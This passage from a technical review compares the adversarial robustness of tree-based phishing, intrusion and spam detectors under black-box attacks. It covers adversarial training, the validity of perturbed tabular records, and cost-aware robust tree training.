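The network's clean accuracy was only 0.857, compared with 0.981 for XGBoost. The index was 71% of clean accuracy for the network, 37% for XGBoost and 81% for the forest. Even these proportions cannot be used to rank the models, because each depends on how well the attack worked.

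Rajhans and Khawarev left the network out of the black-box attacks because attacks that use its exact gradient are stronger in principle. But running Square Attack on all three models, with the same records and number of queries, would have given a common measure of their robustness.

### Training on attacked records

To make the trees more robust, Rajhans and Khawarev used Square Attack at the largest budget, 0.3, to alter training records. They added these records to the training set with their correct labels, enlarging it by a quarter, and retrained the models. The table shows the index under Square Attack in this separate experiment.

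| Data | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.372 | 0.755 |
| | Random forest | 0.769 | 0.720 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.184 | 0.340 |

XGBoost's index on the phishing data doubled, and its clean accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. The random forest became slightly less robust on the same data. Rajhans and Khawarev think examples altered by the full 0.3 were too extreme for a model that was already moderately robust, and they recommend tuning the budget used in training.

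On UNSW-NB15, the forest improved but remained fragile, with an accuracy of 32% at a budget of 0.167 and 7% at 0.3. XGBoost's index on the same data rose by 0.075 under Square Attack and by 0.081 under HopSkipJump. The HopSkipJump gain is useful evidence because a model can learn to resist only the attack used in training. On the phishing data, XGBoost's index under ZOO fell from 0.977 to 0.928 after training. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model became weaker, since ZOO had hardly worked before.

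Training on altered records helps only where an attack happened to find a weak point, while Andriushchenko and Hein's training method accounts for the worst case across the whole ensemble.

### Changes that could not happen

The attacks on the phishing and intrusion detectors could change each feature independently and by fractional amounts. Rajhans and Khawarev say the phishing features have two or three values, although they mention elsewhere that some vary more widely. A feature that is always 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the largest budget allows a change of at most 0.15. If the values are −1, 0 and 1, the limit is 0.3. Neither change is enough to cross a threshold halfway between two neighbouring values.

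The attacks that succeeded must therefore have exploited features with more values, or thresholds close to a valid value. Ordinary training does not avoid such thresholds, as the MNIST models showed. But an adversarial record that relies on a value of 0.1 for "contains a password form" does not describe any real page, and rounding the value to 0 would undo that part of the attack.

UNSW-NB15 raises a different problem because Rajhans and Khawarev replaced the names of protocols, services and connection states with integer codes. Nearby codes do not necessarily represent similar protocols, and the midpoint between two codes has no meaning.

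Other features depend on one another. A connection that sends 5,000 bytes in 10 packets has an average packet size of 500 bytes. If an attacker raises the total to 6,000 bytes without adding packets, the average must rise to 600. An attack that changes only the total produces a record that no connection could generate.

These impossible changes make the models look weaker than they would be against a real attacker, while short or poorly designed searches make them look stronger. The indices are therefore neither upper nor lower bounds on robustness to realistic attacks.

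### Attacks that produce valid records

In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) measured how much the results depend on whether the records are valid. They attacked an intrusion detector built with CatBoost, another boosted-tree system, using 1,000 records with two numerical and two categorical features. Each category had its own column, and a valid record had a 1 in exactly one of the columns for each categorical feature.

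They ran three attacks both in their original form and with a repair step that rounded numbers where necessary and kept only the category with the highest value. They also ran A2PM, an attack that accounts for valid categories and their combinations. The table shows the share of records whose predicted label changed.

| Attack | Original form | With valid categories and numbers |
|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 0% | 0% |
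| Boundary Attack | 68.8% | 9.4% |
| HopSkipJump | 81.8% | 42.9% |
| A2PM | – | 89.2% |

Before repair, HopSkipJump's records contained values as high as 247,739 in columns that should contain only 0 or 1. Repairing the records undid about half of the attack's successes. But A2PM changed more labels than any other attack, and did so in under a second, so this drop does not show that validity protects the detector. The other attacks never searched for valid changes, because their records were repaired only after the attacks had finished.

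Silva and colleagues let A2PM alter numerical features by a ratio of up to 0.2 and swap categories, without a common budget like the one in the phishing experiment. The 89.2% measures vulnerability to plausible changes, which were not necessarily small.

Silva and colleagues also combine several measures into a robustness score from 0 to 100. CatBoost averaged 65, which they label "robust", across the attacks that respected the limits. It scored 13, or "not robust", when only the most effective attack for each goal was counted. ZOO's complete failure raises the average, but a real attacker would use a method that works.

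Many experiments still allow impossible changes to the data. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 53 studies and found that 33 considered which features an attacker can alter and 38 considered structural limits. In one experiment it covered, up to 99% of the generated examples violated the data's constraints.

Newer attacks account for the limits on valid feature changes during the search. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) presents a label-only attack for tabular data with mixed feature types. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) divides network features into those the attacker can modify, those that must then be recalculated and those that stay fixed, but it targets a detector trained by deep reinforcement learning, not a tree ensemble. Djilani and colleagues attacked trees as well as tabular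 foundation models, and their results on trees are more direct evidence that valid changes can defeat a tree-based phishing detector.

### Unequal costs

Valid changes can differ greatly in how hard they are for an attacker to make. An ℓ∞ budget ignores these differences because it lets every feature move by up to the same amount in either direction. Registering a new domain name, for example, costs a spammer less than renting a new server. A feature may also be easy to raise but hard to lower, as in the 2013 PDF malware experiment, where the attacker could only add keywords.

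Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, trained trees with separate limits on how far an attacker could raise or lower each feature. They tested the method on spam links on Twitter, using 25 features and about 423,000 labelled tweets. They rated the cost of each change to the spammer as negligible, low, medium or high. Adding hashtags is easy, but sending far more tweets makes an account look suspicious. Spreading a malicious page over more servers is expensive because the spammer has to rent machines from hosts that tolerate abuse.

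The training algorithm uses these limits when it scores a split. If an attacker can raise a feature by 0.12 but lower it by only 0.03, examples up to 0.12 below the threshold and up to 0.03 above it can switch sides. The algorithm assigns these examples one at a time, putting each on the side that makes the split's score worse.

This search can find worse assignments than the four-case rule does. In the earlier 16-point example, where the four-case rule overrates a split at 1.5, the search puts the movable examples of class 0 on the right and those of class 1 on the left, which gives the true worst score of 0. On four benchmark data sets, it found a worse assignment than the four-case rule for 88% to 99.7% of the splits.

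Yizheng Chen and colleagues measured robustness on the spam data by using the exact program to find the lowest-cost successful attack. In their main cost model, a unit of change has a cost of 1 if it is rated negligible, 2 if low and 4 if medium, and high-cost changes are forbidden. For example, raising a negligible-cost feature by 0.04 and lowering a low-cost one by 0.03 would have a total cost of 0.10.

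| Boosted trees | Accuracy | False alarms | Average cost of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 99.4% | 0.9% | 0.010 |
| Four-case rule, ε = 0.03 | 96.6% | 5.5% | 0.080 |
| Four-case rule, ε = 0.1 | 91.9% | 12.0% | 0.156 |
| Cost-aware, limits of 0.12, 0.06, 0.03 and 0 | 96.5% | 4.1% | 0.106 |
| Cost-aware, limits of 0.09, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.03 | 97.8% | 2.7% | 0.104 |

The model with limits of 0.12, 0.06, 0.03 and 0 had an evasion cost 10.6 times that of the standard model. Model size may explain part of the difference, since the standard model had 30 trees of depth 8 and the robust ones had 150 trees of depth 24. The comparison with the four-case rule is fairer because both models had the same number of trees and maximum depth. Cost-aware training raised the evasion cost by about a third over the four-case rule, from 0.080 to 0.106, at almost the same accuracy.

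The four-case rule with ε = 0.1 produced the highest evasion cost, but it wrongly flagged 12% of legitimate tweets. Wider limits in cost-aware training did not reliably help either. With limits of 0.32, 0.16, 0.08 and 0, accuracy fell to 93.9% and evasion cost fell to 0.034, so a defender has to tune the limits even when the cost ratings are right.
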